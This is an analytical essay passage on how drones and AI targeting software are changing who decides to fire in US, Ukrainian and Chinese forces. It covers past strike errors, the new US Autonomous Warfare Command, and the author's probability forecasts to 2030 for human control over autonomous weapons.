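Doctrine barely covered the most disputed question of the first wave: whom the United States could kill outside its declared war zones. Presidents set those rules themselves. President Obama's guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians, and it specified which officials had to review a case. The government kept the text secret until 2016. President Trump replaced it with looser rules in 2017, President Biden tightened them again, and in early 2025 news organisations reported that Trump had again given commanders more discretion. None of these changes required revising a manual,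 so an inspector who followed only doctrine would have missed them.

Even the strict standard depended on what officials counted as knowing. In a signature strike, the attackers infer from people's behaviour that they are militants, without knowing who they are. The CIA used such strikes widely in Pakistan from 2008. In January 2015 it hit a compound there after hundreds of hours of surveillance and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Nobody had suspected they were there, because the surveillance showed who went in and out and the hostages never went out. The White House said afterwards that officials had been nearly certain no civilians were present.

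Target-ranking software does something similar when it labels a person by patterns of movement and contacts. The standard of proof can be very high even when the evidence cannot show the one fact that matters.

### More people watching

Drone video also changed who supervised a strike. Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video of a compound and then personally chose the size of the bomb. The general thought this was responsible because he would have to answer for the consequences. Singer worries that a general who does a captain's job neglects his own, and that subordinates learn to wait for him to decide.

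Extra analysts can also spot civilians without their warning reaching the commander accurately. On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Video analysts in Florida reported at least one child. The crew disputed this, and the description that reached the ground commander was "adolescents". Helicopters attacked and killed as many as 23 civilians. The Army's investigation blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew, who had wanted the vehicles to be hostile.

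### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker. Intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla. Staff found one and followed it for about eight hours with up to six Reapers, the Predator's larger successor. They saw the driver make several stops and load what they took for explosives. When he parked in a courtyard, the commander of the strike cell approved a single missile. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers.

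The chairman of the Joint Chiefs first called the strike "righteous". By the time the Pentagon admitted the mistake, 19 days after the strike, reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no breach of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

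The Kabul strike had extensive human supervision, but the people involved did not check the target independently. A person made every decision, no AI is known to have taken part, and the team had hours where the brigade's analyst may have minutes. If six reviewers worked independently and each had a 40 percent chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). In Kabul, everyone started from the same report about a white Corolla, so they mostly interpreted the footage from all six cameras with the same assumption in mind.

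Pressure explains part of the result. The team expected an attack at any moment and treated the strike as self-defence, and a wrong decision to hold fire could have killed many people. But a check has to work under that kind of pressure. Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of arguing against the prevailing view. In the brigade, that job would suit an analyst who had first seen the truck without the box the software drew around it.

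### Ukraine's change from below

Ukraine's drone war began with volunteers in 2014, when a group called Aerorozvidka started flying commercial drones for army units in the east. The group also developed the first version of Delta, a shared digital map on which drone crews, scouts and intelligence officers mark what they find. A unit near a marked vehicle can see it on the map and arrange an attack without waiting for a report to pass through several headquarters. The government formally approved Delta for use across the armed forces in February 2023, after units had already used it in combat for a year.

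The defence ministry has since added software called Avengers, which searches live drone video for vehicles. In 2025 the ministry said Avengers was finding up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or slightly more than one a minute. That figure counts detections and does not show how many were duplicates or mistakes. A person still has to decide which of the detected equipment to attack.

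First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer through video goggles, do most of the attacking. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a report from the British institute RUSI, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukrainian officials have since given figures of around 80 percent. Artillery still helps cause the damage credited to drones by forcing vehicles to stop or soldiers to take cover. The RUSI report also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets.

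Kyiv steers this effort mainly through a points system rather than doctrine. Units upload video of each hit, earn points for it and spend the points on new equipment. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points, and the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six. A points table is easier to change than a manual and probably affects more decisions, because a crew with one drone left and two possible targets knows which would earn more points. The videos also form a record of what each crew hit, and few armies have ever collected one so thorough. The record covers successes better than mistakes, however, because crews earn no points for uploading a strike on a civilian.

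### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

An FPV pilot most often loses the radio link near the end of the flight. Russian jammers sit close to the vehicles they protect, and as the drone descends, trees and hills block the signal even without jamming. Engineers therefore added automatic final guidance. The pilot flies to within a few hundred metres of the target and marks it on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact.

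In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar (2025) reports that such aids raise the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. A unit needs an average of five drones for each hit at a 20 percent success rate, but only 1.3 at 75 percent. These estimates come largely from people who build or use the systems, so the gain may be smaller in difficult conditions, but even half of it would persuade most commanders to use the aids.

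Armies can get around jamming without automating their drones. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it works, and a person does all the steering and can still turn the drone away. Anyone who argues that jamming leaves no choice except autonomy should have to explain why a cable would not work for the mission in question.

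### Functions in service and claims of full autonomy

Manufacturers and journalists often use "autonomous" for anything from a steering aid to a machine that hunts alone. By late 2025 the public record on Ukraine supported roughly this picture:

| Function | What a person still did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles in video | Decided whether to attack | In routine use |
| Flying without satellite navigation, by matching the ground to stored images | Chose the route and the target | In use on some longer-range drones |
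| Holding a marked target in the last few hundred metres | Chose and marked the target | In use, though most FPV drones lacked it |
| Sharing out a task among several drones | Approved the attack | One company's software used more than 100 times, usually with small groups |
| Searching an area and attacking what it finds | Set the area and the type of target | A few claims, hardly any confirmed |

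The best-known claim in the last row is about the Saker Scout, whose Ukrainian maker told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without an operator. Such a mode is technically plausible, and soldiers who keep losing the link to their drones have an obvious reason to use it. But Bondar concluded in 2025 that systems on the battlefield were only partly autonomous and that people still made the decision to attack.

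Video of a drone diving into a tank looks the same whether a pilot marked the tank or the software picked it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the drone's log, which is usually lost when the drone burns unless the ground station keeps a copy. Wreckage or advertising can confirm the second and third rows, but the last row is very hard to rule out because a single software setting can turn final guidance into a search for a new target.

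### Washington's drone orders and reorganisations

The United States had tried to catch up before the present administration. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a project to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 after technical and purchasing problems, and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A Senate staff member said that buying the drones had been easier than turning them into trained, organised units that a commander could use.

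In June 2025 President Trump signed executive orders on drones, including *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*. Hegseth followed in July with a memo that treated small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and let colonels and Navy captains approve purchases. Neither the orders nor the memo changed the rules on human judgment in the use of weapons. But a brigade commander who buys a drone may also be choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether it abandons the attack or looks for another vehicle when it loses its target.

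The next steps moved authority up again. In April 2026 Hegseth was planning an autonomous warfare command modelled on the one that runs special operations raids, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. It would have been part of an existing combatant command. On 1 July the Pentagon put all unmanned and autonomous systems under one manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The aim was faster development and fielding at scale, according to the announcement reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The change took authority from the military services, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

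### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a separate four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the buying and training that the Army, Navy or Air Force normally does. US Special Operations Command is the usual precedent for such a command. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, and he wants operators and engineers to revise equipment together in short cycles.

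A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its heads are Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings |
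| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the proposed powers over purchasing and other service-like authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its basic work |

The career-field direction does not appear to have become public by 5 December, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the team met its first deadline.

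The last date looks the least secure, because a new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the memo says, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which could produce a headquarters with a smaller remit. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds also depend on a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already warned that progress on drones and other priorities would need steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough.

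The services are reorganising anyway. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each is to set up its own component of the command. The Army issued its order on 1 October, the day after the speech. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) calls the new body the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, while *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) calls it the Futures and Autonomy Command. The Army is adding autonomy to the work of the organisation that studies how it will fight in future, and ideas from there often reach doctrine writers.

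### Who would write the drone doctrine

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in June, before Hegseth's speech. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) calls it the "United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command". The Arms Control Association says its duties would include "force generation, joint training, interoperability, doctrine development, and operational employment". Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon would have to create it. The Arms Control Association says the draft would mandate the command, but the committee's own summary uses the word "permitting". The summary is probably right, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* also reports that senators chose to allow the command without requiring it.

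The same article says that the separate drone branches that Ukraine created in 2024 and Russia in 2025 influenced the senators, who debated at length whether a combatant command was the right form. The plan is to centralise the work first and return the training of drone units to the services later.

That plan makes the early years especially important, because the command would probably write the first full set of procedures for many drones and the services would inherit them. One argument for this is that a single office could require the same human check on every drone that hunts vehicles, so a brigade could not get a weaker check by choosing a different supplier. The danger is that leaders judged on the office's stated mission could undervalue such checks, since the time a check takes is easier to measure than the mistakes it prevents. The mission statement in the November memo includes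 building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that each drone should cost less than what it destroys or what the enemy spends to stop it. It does not mention doctrine, testing or human judgment.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told a conference in June that a human must remain the "final decider" and that Pentagon policy alone was too weak to guarantee this. He said that, having spent 36 years in uniform, he understood the wish to be left alone. If the command is created through delegated powers, its drone procedures will rest on the kind of policy he considers too weak.

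### Robotics career fields

Hegseth also announced new job specialities in each military department to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path. The Navy had started earlier. Correll (2024) reports in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* that the Navy planned a "small and selective" first group.

The Army's first ten robotics technicians graduated on 2 October 2026 after a 19-week course in AI skills, programming, drones, ground robots and electronic warfare (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). The idea for the job dates from 2022. Graduates will advise commanders at brigade level and above, where the programme's designer, Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, had found that people did not understand how to fit robots into operations. The job belongs to Army Special Forces for now, but the acting chief of staff says the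 whole Army will adopt it.

Such an adviser could tell the commander of the brigade with the truck what a score of 87 means, when the software last changed and what a drone does after losing its target. Whether he does will depend partly on the course, and the published account of it does not mention practice in spotting wrong targets.

Neither job leads to the top ranks. A Navy rating is an occupation for enlisted sailors, and the Army's technicians are warrant officers, specialists who rank below commissioned officers and do not become generals. Congress did much more for naval aviators in 1926, when it reserved the command of carriers for them. A useful sign in the services' new career rules would therefore be a path for commissioned officers to the command of large units.

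### How the two waves fit the explanations of change

| Fact to record | Predator and Reaper | Ukraine's small drones |
|---|---|---|
| First combat use | Bosnia, 1995, unarmed; Afghanistan, October 2001, armed | Volunteers' drones from 2014; mass use after 2022 |
| First formal doctrine | Shared manual on tactics in August 2006 | Hard to date; Delta approved in February 2023, a separate drone branch in 2024 |
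| Who controlled promotion | The Air Force, which promoted drone pilots at below-average rates for years | The army at first, then also the new branch |
| Who made the firing decision before and after | Before, aircrew over the target; afterwards, a remote crew, often with senior officers watching and approving | Before, mostly artillery commanders; afterwards, drone crews and their unit commanders, with software steering some final approaches |
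| What forced the change | Targets that left before an attack aircraft arrived; later, demand from two wars and pressure from Gates | Shortages of shells, cheap parts and jamming |

The first wave is some of the best modern evidence for Posen's theory. A civilian leader, worried about losing two wars, pushed a service to expand its use of drones, which it undervalued. But the change had begun seven years earlier, when Jumper had the drone armed. He was the kind of respected senior officer whom Rosen would expect to matter.

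Rosen's claim about promotion fits the drone case less well. The Air Force multiplied its drone pilots while promotion boards were passing them over, so a service under outside pressure can expand a way of fighting without rewarding the people who do it. Rosen could answer that the Air Force never made drones central to its idea of war, and its leaders did keep treating fighters and bombers as the core of the service. The dispute over pilots also supports Kier, since the Army and the Air Force flew closely related aircraft under very different rules about who could fly them.

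Ukraine fits Grissom's account of change from below, at least in the early years. Volunteers and front-line units worked out the methods, and the state later approved Delta, the points scheme and the new branch. By 2025 the government was directing much of the change through money, which none of the main explanations covers in much detail.

The American response to Ukraine looks like Posen's model again: a foreign war alarms civilian leaders, who then overrule the services with help from unconventional insiders such as Strasiser. This time, though, the civilians are trying to instill by order a habit of quick improvisation that Ukrainian units learned because they were under fire. They can create the headquarters by decree, but American brigades will still have to learn most of the practice for themselves, and as they learn, each will decide how closely to check a truck.

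## Forecasting how autonomy will enter command and targeting

Armed services fought with carriers, guided bombs and drones before writing common doctrine for them. The delay ranged from about one year to nearly four decades, so these cases are a better guide to whether AI will be used before doctrine is written than to how long the doctrine will take.

| Case | First combat use | First formal doctrine | Lag | Who decided to fire before | Who decided afterwards |
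|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carriers | February 1942 | June 1943, for carrier task forces | About 1 year; 14 from the Panama exercise | Admiral of the battle line | Flight leaders and fighter directors |
| Laser-guided bombs | 1968 | By 2007, joint rules on estimating civilian harm | Up to 39 years | Aircrew, by eye | Staffs for many aim points; senior officers for riskier strikes |
| Armed Predator | October 2001 | August 2006, shared manual of tactics | About 5 years | Aircrew over the target | Remote crew, often with senior officers approving |
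| Ukraine's small drones | 2014; mass use from 2022 | February 2023, approval of Delta | 9 years, or 1 from mass use | Mostly artillery commanders | Drone crews and their unit commanders |

The lags depend on what counts as doctrine. The US Navy's battle plans gave carriers a supporting role in 1930, 12 years before carriers fought, and Ukraine's approval of Delta authorised a tool rather than a way of fighting. The four lags average 13 or 14 years, but none of them is close to that. Target-finding software looks like one of the quicker cases. In February 2024 it helped US Central Command narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the joint targeting revision that anticipates action started by machines followed in April 2026.

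In each case the decision to fire mostly moved to other people. With carriers it moved down to flight leaders, and with guided bombs much of it moved up to staffs and generals. Machines took over only the last stage of the attack, when a torpedo homed in on a propeller or a drone steered itself onto a marked tank. The closest precedent for a machine deciding to fire is Patriot's automatic mode, and the Army partly reversed that after two fatal mistakes. These histories are therefore fairly weak evidence that machines will take over decisions to attack.

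### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Software changes faster than ships or aircraft. If a contractor updates a targeting program every six weeks and the Joint Staff revises the relevant publication every three years, one edition will cover 26 versions of the program. The Pentagon took just over ten years to replace its first directive on autonomy in weapons, and Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new directive was "not a major policy change". Yearly reviews should shorten that interval, though a review can end without any change. Manuals will probably describe AI in general terms and leave the most important details to software settings and unit procedures.

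Suppliers also know more than they did in the carrier case. Reeves's own sailors worked out how to land aircraft faster, but a brigade can't work out why a program scored a truck at 87. The knowledge is also spread across services and companies. CSIS describes the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force each building on or beside Maven, while the Army has hired rival teams under Lockheed Martin and Anduril, and drone makers ship their own control software. CSIS regards this as a military weakness. It has mixed effects on human control, because no single update can remove or restore a check everywhere.

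Unlike a bomb, AI also drafts the options a commander chooses from. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that built courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a radar measures a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures one at 38. A software agent may classify both as the same vehicle, and the operator's map then shows only one.

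Davidovic argues that human judgment becomes ineffective wherever such agents do this work. The claim seems too strong for the truck beside the farm, since an analyst can still open the raw video. It is more convincing for a map that combines thousands of sensor readings, because nobody will combine them again by hand. Davidovic accepts that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice, and the three histories offer little help in forecasting them.

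Rapid AI progress makes today's software a poor guide to that of 2029. The simplest argument for a human check has been that analysts recognise objects better than software does. Once that stops being true for ordinary cases, defenders of the check will need arguments that are harder to make, such as that one program could repeat the same mistake in every file.

### Changes that failed

Carriers, guided bombs and drones are well known because they succeeded. The US Army had much less success when it reorganised its divisions for nuclear war in 1956 and 1957. General Maxwell Taylor, its chief of staff, replaced each infantry division's three regiments with five "battle groups", spread out so that one bomb could not destroy them all. The Army wrote the doctrine for this "pentomic division" before anyone had fought that way and before it had radios good enough to link such scattered units. Commanders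 found five groups hard to direct, and each group was too weak for a long conventional fight. President Kennedy announced a replacement in 1961, and no pentomic division ever went to war.

In this case doctrine came before use, and the doctrine failed. It had appealed partly because it made the Army look modern while the Air Force was winning the budget argument. The passage on machine-started action in the 2026 targeting revision also describes a future way of fighting, so its inclusion in an approved publication is weak evidence that units will ever fight that way.

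In the 1960s, the Navy's destroyers flew DASH, a small remote-controlled helicopter that dropped torpedoes on submarines. The Navy bought more than 700 and lost about half, mostly in accidents. By about 1970 it had given up on the idea, and helicopters with crews took over the work.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of cases matters. It estimates the chance of another success as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n past cases. Three successes in three cases give 80 percent. Adding two failures, the pentomic division and DASH, lowers the estimate to 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because nobody has a full list of the changes armed forces have tried, but the difference between them is a good reason to keep the probability ranges wide.

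### Five routes into use

Autonomy will probably advance furthest in missile and drone defence by 2030. If 40 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only 24 shots. Directive 3000.09 already exempts most such defences from senior review. Rules of engagement are therefore likely to change first, to let crews leave an automatic mode on.

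Political pressure points the same way. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force says it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November Hegseth also issued corrected guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster buying gives crews more weapons that could fire automatically, but does not by itself give them permission to use them that way. Shooting down another friendly aircraft would slow this route more than anything else, particularly near civilian airports.

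Final guidance under jamming needs even less permission. US policy classes a drone that holds a target its pilot has marked as semi-autonomous, so the software can change before tactics, techniques and procedures do. A drone that looks for a new target when it loses the old one is a larger step. CSIS writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more cautious and fits the rest of the public evidence better. Fibre-optic cables will slow this route to autonomy. So will the risk of misidentification, because Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, which a drone hunting alone could easily confuse.

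Software already ranks targets routinely, and it will probably next pair each target with a weapon. An officer who dislikes the weapon may then have to send back the whole recommendation, which makes accepting it easier. Software settings would change first and unit SOPs soon after. Another strike like Minab, or a directive that covers the software, could slow this down. The definition CSIS proposes would cover software that can both select and engage targets by itself, but not a program that only ranks targets and then waits.

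Autonomy could also enter targeting through batch approval, a less discussed route. Commanders have long signed lists of planned targets, and AI makes it tempting to do the same with targets found an hour ago. If 2 percent of proposals are wrong, a batch of 50 contains at least one wrong target 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An officer can still remove it, but only by checking the targets one by one, which is the work batch approval was meant to avoid. Orders delegating strike authority would probably change first. Lawyers are the main constraint, because the duty to weigh expected civilian harm applies to each attack, however many targets are approved together.

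Machine-started actions under human monitoring will begin with sensors. A program that sends a drone for a second look at a truck breaks no rule, and joint doctrine already allows for something like it. Davidovic quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as calling for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also describes a $100 million prize from the Defense Innovation Unit for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. A machine given an order such as "keep ammunition off the valley road" would have to work out what counts as ammunition and how to keep it off the road. The software will change first for sensors. Extending this to weapons requires a change to the policy directive or approval from senior officials, and either could take years.

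### What is known about China

Chinese military writers usually insist that a human commander decides, although American officers often justify faster decisions by pointing to China. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Articles that explicitly gave commanders final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from wider coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that gave commanders final authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Because *PLA Daily* prints what the leadership permits, these keyword counts show an official position rather than what officers believe.

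Other Chinese texts give machines a larger role. The Washington Times (2026) describes one in which the military author Chai Shan predicts that uncrewed aircraft will fight under AI "decision-making and management systems". By contrast, the South China Morning Post reports that a *PLA Daily* article from June 2026 called AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear a "severe threat". The two texts are compatible if a commander gives the overall order and software directs the aircraft, but this would leave people between the commander and the aircraft very little to decide.

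Beijing's reluctance to delegate makes that arrangement more plausible. In most PLA units a political commissar shares responsibility with the commander, and a party committee oversees major decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four *PLA Daily* articles since July that argue for more freedom at the front. One says that troops who had to ask for approval "level by level" missed their targets. It proposes that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, with larger operations staying under central command.

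In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command*, RAND researchers Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe three futures in which China delegates fully, delegates unevenly, or stays centralised. They expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete. In the uneven case, senior leaders favour delegation but mid-level commanders don't trust their own subordinates, and senior commanders more often bypass the units in between to give orders directly, which AI would make easier.

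Several researchers think Chinese leaders want AI partly because they distrust their officers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, find that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weak officers. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that leaders could use AI in command to bypass disloyal officers. Purges have added to the problem, and by August 2026 only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were still filled.

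Lim doubts the plan will work, because frightened officers send up false reports, which the software then learns from. He notes that this problem affects programs built on readiness reports much more than those built on sensor data. China's target recognition could therefore become very good while its campaign-planning software misleads the people using it.

Less is known about what the PLA has fielded. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and the requests do not show what the PLA adopted. Chinese state television showed a drone swarm called Atlas in March 2026. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that an institute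 of the state electronics group CETC says China is moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment". CETC sells such technology, so it has an interest in saying this, although the institute also warns that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat.

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks the front-line experience that drove change in Ukraine. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) ask in *Peace Disease* whether it is ready for a major war. None of this shows that China has removed people from decisions to attack. China's example can still speed up American changes, because officials respond to what they think a rival is about to do.

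### Competition against the wish for control

Some officers and analysts expect competition to remove people from decisions regardless of doctrine, because a side that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. The advantage of skipping approval depends on how much of the total time it takes. Suppose a strike on a truck takes 20 minutes: eight to find and check it, two to approve the attack, and ten for the missile to arrive. Dropping approval would save 10 percent of that time. If software cuts the first step to one minute, the total falls to 13 minutes and approval takes about 15 percent of it. But if a drone is 30 seconds from a base, a ten-second approval uses a third of the time left to stop it.

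The argument from speed is strong for defence but rather weak for attacks on stationary targets. In attack, competition adds pressure mainly through the number of targets. A headquarters that finds ten times as many targets would need ten times as many officers to approve them with the same care. It is more likely to shorten the check or approve targets in batches than to abolish approval, because signing takes little time and protects everyone below the person who signs.

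The opposite view is that commanders will keep people in the process because they like control and fear mistakes. Plenty of evidence supports this. Generals watched Predator video for hours, the Army added a consent setting to Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns, and *PLA Daily* defends the commander's authority year after year. But a commander's wish to control his force does not protect the analyst's judgment. The commander may prefer software that behaves consistently to a junior officer who argues. Commanders also fear delay as well as error, and those who bypassed the warnings before Minab chose speed.

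Armed forces may also respond to the same technology in opposite ways. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that US forces use AI in ways that take advantage of mission command, while Chinese leaders may use it to avoid delegating. Until 2030, people will probably keep formal approval over most attacks but spend less time on each one and see less of the evidence before software has shaped it. The likely exception is defence against drones and missiles, where people will often stop approving each shot, even formally.

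### Forecasts to 2030

The probabilities below are the author's judgment as of 5 December 2026, not the output of a model. Ranges show the estimates a reasonable reader might reach from the same evidence.

| By | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | The Pentagon publishes a revised Directive 3000.09 | 75–90% |
| 31 December 2028 | The latest public version still contains "appropriate levels of human judgment" | 75–90% |
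| 31 December 2028 | A US official or document confirms on the record that a land-based unit in combat let a counter-drone weapon fire without a person approving each shot | 60–80% |
| 31 December 2029 | An official report, court record or named official shows that one US approval covered ten or more AI-proposed targets | 55–75% |
| 31 December 2029 | Two independent technical examinations confirm that a Russian or Ukrainian drone found and attacked a target nobody had selected | 60–80% |
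| 31 December 2030 | The US government acknowledges using a weapon in combat that chose for itself which vehicles or people on land to attack | 20–40% |
| 31 December 2030 | The Pentagon or a service publishes a minimum review time or error-detection score for users of target-ranking software | 10–25% |
| 31 December 2030 | An official Chinese defence publication states that a machine may attack people without a commander's approval | 2–8% |

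The revised directive is overdue, and the main risk to the first forecast is that the Pentagon will restrict access to the text. The human-judgment phrase will probably survive because it forbids so little that the Pentagon has almost no reason to remove it. Its survival would therefore not prove that people have control in practice.

An autonomous attack on land has perhaps a 45 to 65 percent chance of happening. The forecast for an acknowledged attack is lower because a government can use such a weapon and call it semi-autonomous. An order to attack a "specific target group" is loose enough to allow that label. The forecast for a published minimum is low because the Pentagon dislikes fixed numbers, as it showed in 2018 when it dropped the civilian-casualty cut-off from doctrine. A new law or a bad accident could change that quickly.

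### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Sign of firmer human control | Sign of weaker human control |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | Training, interface and audit duties extend to target-ranking software | Wider exemptions or fewer senior approvals |
| Defence authorization law | Incident reports and records of how software selected targets become compulsory | The wording stays with the Pentagon |
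| Pentagon office for responsible AI | It fills its ten posts | It stays near the three it had filled in February 2026 |
| Analysts' skills | Units test analysts without the software and publish the results | Nobody measures whether skills decline |
| Counter-drone rules | Crews must test automatic modes against recordings of friendly traffic | Automatic fire spreads from drones to crewed aircraft or vehicles |
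| Joint targeting doctrine | It names the person who must check a machine's proposal | "May start" becomes "can start" for actions that lead to a strike |
| Chinese purchases and writing | Experienced officers fill the vacant command posts | Large orders for command software replace short trials, and claims about the commander's final authority become rarer |

The staffing figure comes from GAO, as reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The office has existed in its present role since 2022, so lack of time is a poor excuse. Congress may require the Pentagon to collect the evidence on skills. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "retention of essential warfighter skills". If the provision becomes law, an assessment that includes tests,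 and not just commanders' opinions, will be more useful than most policy statements.

An indicator deserves more weight when it requires the Pentagon to take money or time from something else. Adding seven staff to an oversight office would do that, as would having a brigade's analysts work without the software one night a month, but issuing a new principle on human judgment would not. The robotics career rules, which Vincent reports were due on 4 December, will be an early chance to apply this test. The probability of a published minimum standard should rise to perhaps 30 percent if the rules require operators to pass an examination that includes wrong targets, and should stay the same if they cover only flying, repair and programming.
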